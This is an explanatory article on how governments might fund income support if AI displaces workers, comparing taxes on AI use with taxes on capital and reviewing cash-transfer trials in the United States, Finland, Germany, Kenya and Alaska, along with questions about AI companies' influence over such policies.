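Income and payroll taxes provide most federal revenue. The government generally taxes wages more heavily than capital, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, federal revenue would shrink as a share of the economy just as more people needed help. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this. OpenAI's paper suggested higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and new taxes related to automated labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI, which the government could measure by tokens, computing or revenue.

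A tax on AI use sounds fair, since the company that replaces its staff would pay. The amounts may not work, however. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending, the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with only three cents of AI. American workers and employers together pay about 15.3 cents in Social Security and Medicare taxes on a dollar of ordinary wages. If the same three-cent ratio applied to wages across the economy, replacing that revenue would require a tax on AI spending of

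15.3 ÷ 3 = 5.1, or 510%.

Few businesses would pay such a tax if they could use a foreign model or run an open-weight one themselves. The tax would also fall on a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis, not just on an employer who dismisses people. The other 97 cents becomes profit, lower prices or higher pay for someone else, and governments can tax it through levies on profits, capital gains and consumption. These levies are more likely than a robot tax to raise the money.

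### What the cash trials found

Researchers have tested regular cash payments in several countries. In a trial in parts of Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023, OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50.

| Programme | Payment | Recipients | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
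| OpenResearch, United States | $1,000 a month | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | Three years | Employment 2 percentage points lower; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | €560 a month | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | Two years, 2017–2018 | About six more days of work in the second year |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany | €1,200 a month | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | Three years, 2021–2024 | No clear change; about 40 hours a week in both groups |
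| GiveDirectly, Kenya | About $22.50 a month | Every adult in 44 villages, with other villages on different schedules | 12 years, from 2018 | No fall in total work in early results; some moved from wages to self-employment |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | A yearly dividend, $1,000 in 2025 | Almost every resident, including children | Since 1982, with no end date | No clear effect on total employment; more part-time work |

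The American trial is the strongest evidence that a sizeable payment reduces work somewhat. Eva Vivalt and colleagues also reported in 2024 that recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. That is 13% of the extra $11,400 a year they received, so most of the money still raised their incomes. Recipients used much of the freed time for leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, which is disappointing for people who had hoped a basic income would let workers hold out for better ones.

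In the narrower Finnish trial, the €560 replaced a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size, so most recipients were not much richer, but they kept the money if they found a job. They worked slightly more than the comparison group in the second year. However, the government changed the rules for ordinary benefits that year, which affected the comparison group more, so researchers can't attribute the whole difference to the basic income.

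The German trial found no drop in work, which surprised many critics. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives and saved a good part of the money. With only 122 recipients, though, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one. The recipients were also all single, with middle incomes and no children at home.

In a trial in Kenya, the organisers paid whole villages, promising some of them monthly payments for 12 years and others the same monthly amount for two years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared the two groups after about two years, when both had received similar sums, and found that the villages promised 12 years of payments had started more businesses. People evidently plan differently when they know the payments will last.

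Alaska's dividend comes closest to a permanent payment to everyone, but it is far too small to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, while total employment hardly changed. One likely reason is that residents spent their dividends locally, which created work for other Alaskans. A trial with scattered recipients could not have shown this effect.

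### From a trial to a permanent payment

A trial of temporary payments can mislead in either direction about how much people would work if the payments were for life. Someone paid for three years would be unwise to abandon a career, so they may work more than they would with a lifelong payment. But they might also take a course or a long break while the money lasts, and so work less.

A small trial also does not affect the wider economy. If every American adult received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. People would also face higher taxes to cover the $3.24 trillion cost, and those taxes could discourage work more than the payments themselves. Participants in the OpenResearch trial did not face those taxes.

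The trial results would mean something different if jobs were scarce. The American recipients who cut their hours gave up pay they could have earned. If ten people apply for every vacancy, one person who stops looking improves the chances of the other nine, and total employment may hardly change. Opponents would then have much less reason to worry about people working less, and whether people could live on the money would matter far more. Most trial participants had other income, but $12,000 a year by itself is below the US poverty line of roughly $16,000 for a person living alone.

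A better trial would pay everyone in a town with high unemployment for ten years or more. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research and trials of economic policies, although Fortune (2026) found few details when the company announced it. At $12,000 a year per adult, that sum would cover a town of about 1,700 adults for a decade. Such a trial could show how the payments affect local rents, businesses and family life when jobs are scarce. The money would come from outside the town, so the trial couldn't show the effect of national taxes, which would remain unknown until a country tried the policy.

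### Whether the companies keep control

Critics can reasonably be suspicious when a company proposes to compensate the people it puts out of work. An income plan may quiet public anger while the company keeps deciding which models to train, how to use them internally and when to release them. Someone who received $1,000 a month from an AI fund would have no more say in these decisions than before. If contributions were voluntary, companies could also threaten to stop paying whenever a government proposed stricter rules.

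Amodei responds that he has asked for mandatory testing as well as income support. He also worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In its framework, Anthropic says it would support rules to slow the displacement of workers if disruption reached the middle tier, provided the rules applied to every firm. It also accepts that voluntary action can't replace a government response.

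This is a good answer to the charge that income support is only a distraction. Workers may need money whether or not regulators can block a model, and neither reform should have to wait for the other. It is less convincing against the charge that the companies are setting the terms. Anthropic promises to pay its "fair share" of the cost but names no tax rate, so the promise costs it nothing until Congress writes a bill. Supporting a specific rate in a bill with some chance of passing would be much better evidence that it is willing to pay.

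Existing capital accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold shares in AI companies. This would give people more of the gains if those companies do very well. But a safety rule that cut profits would then cost them money, giving millions of voters the same conflict of interest as a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates. They would lose much less with a fund that owned companies of every kind. Taxes would also let the public share in the gains without depending on any one company's goodwill.
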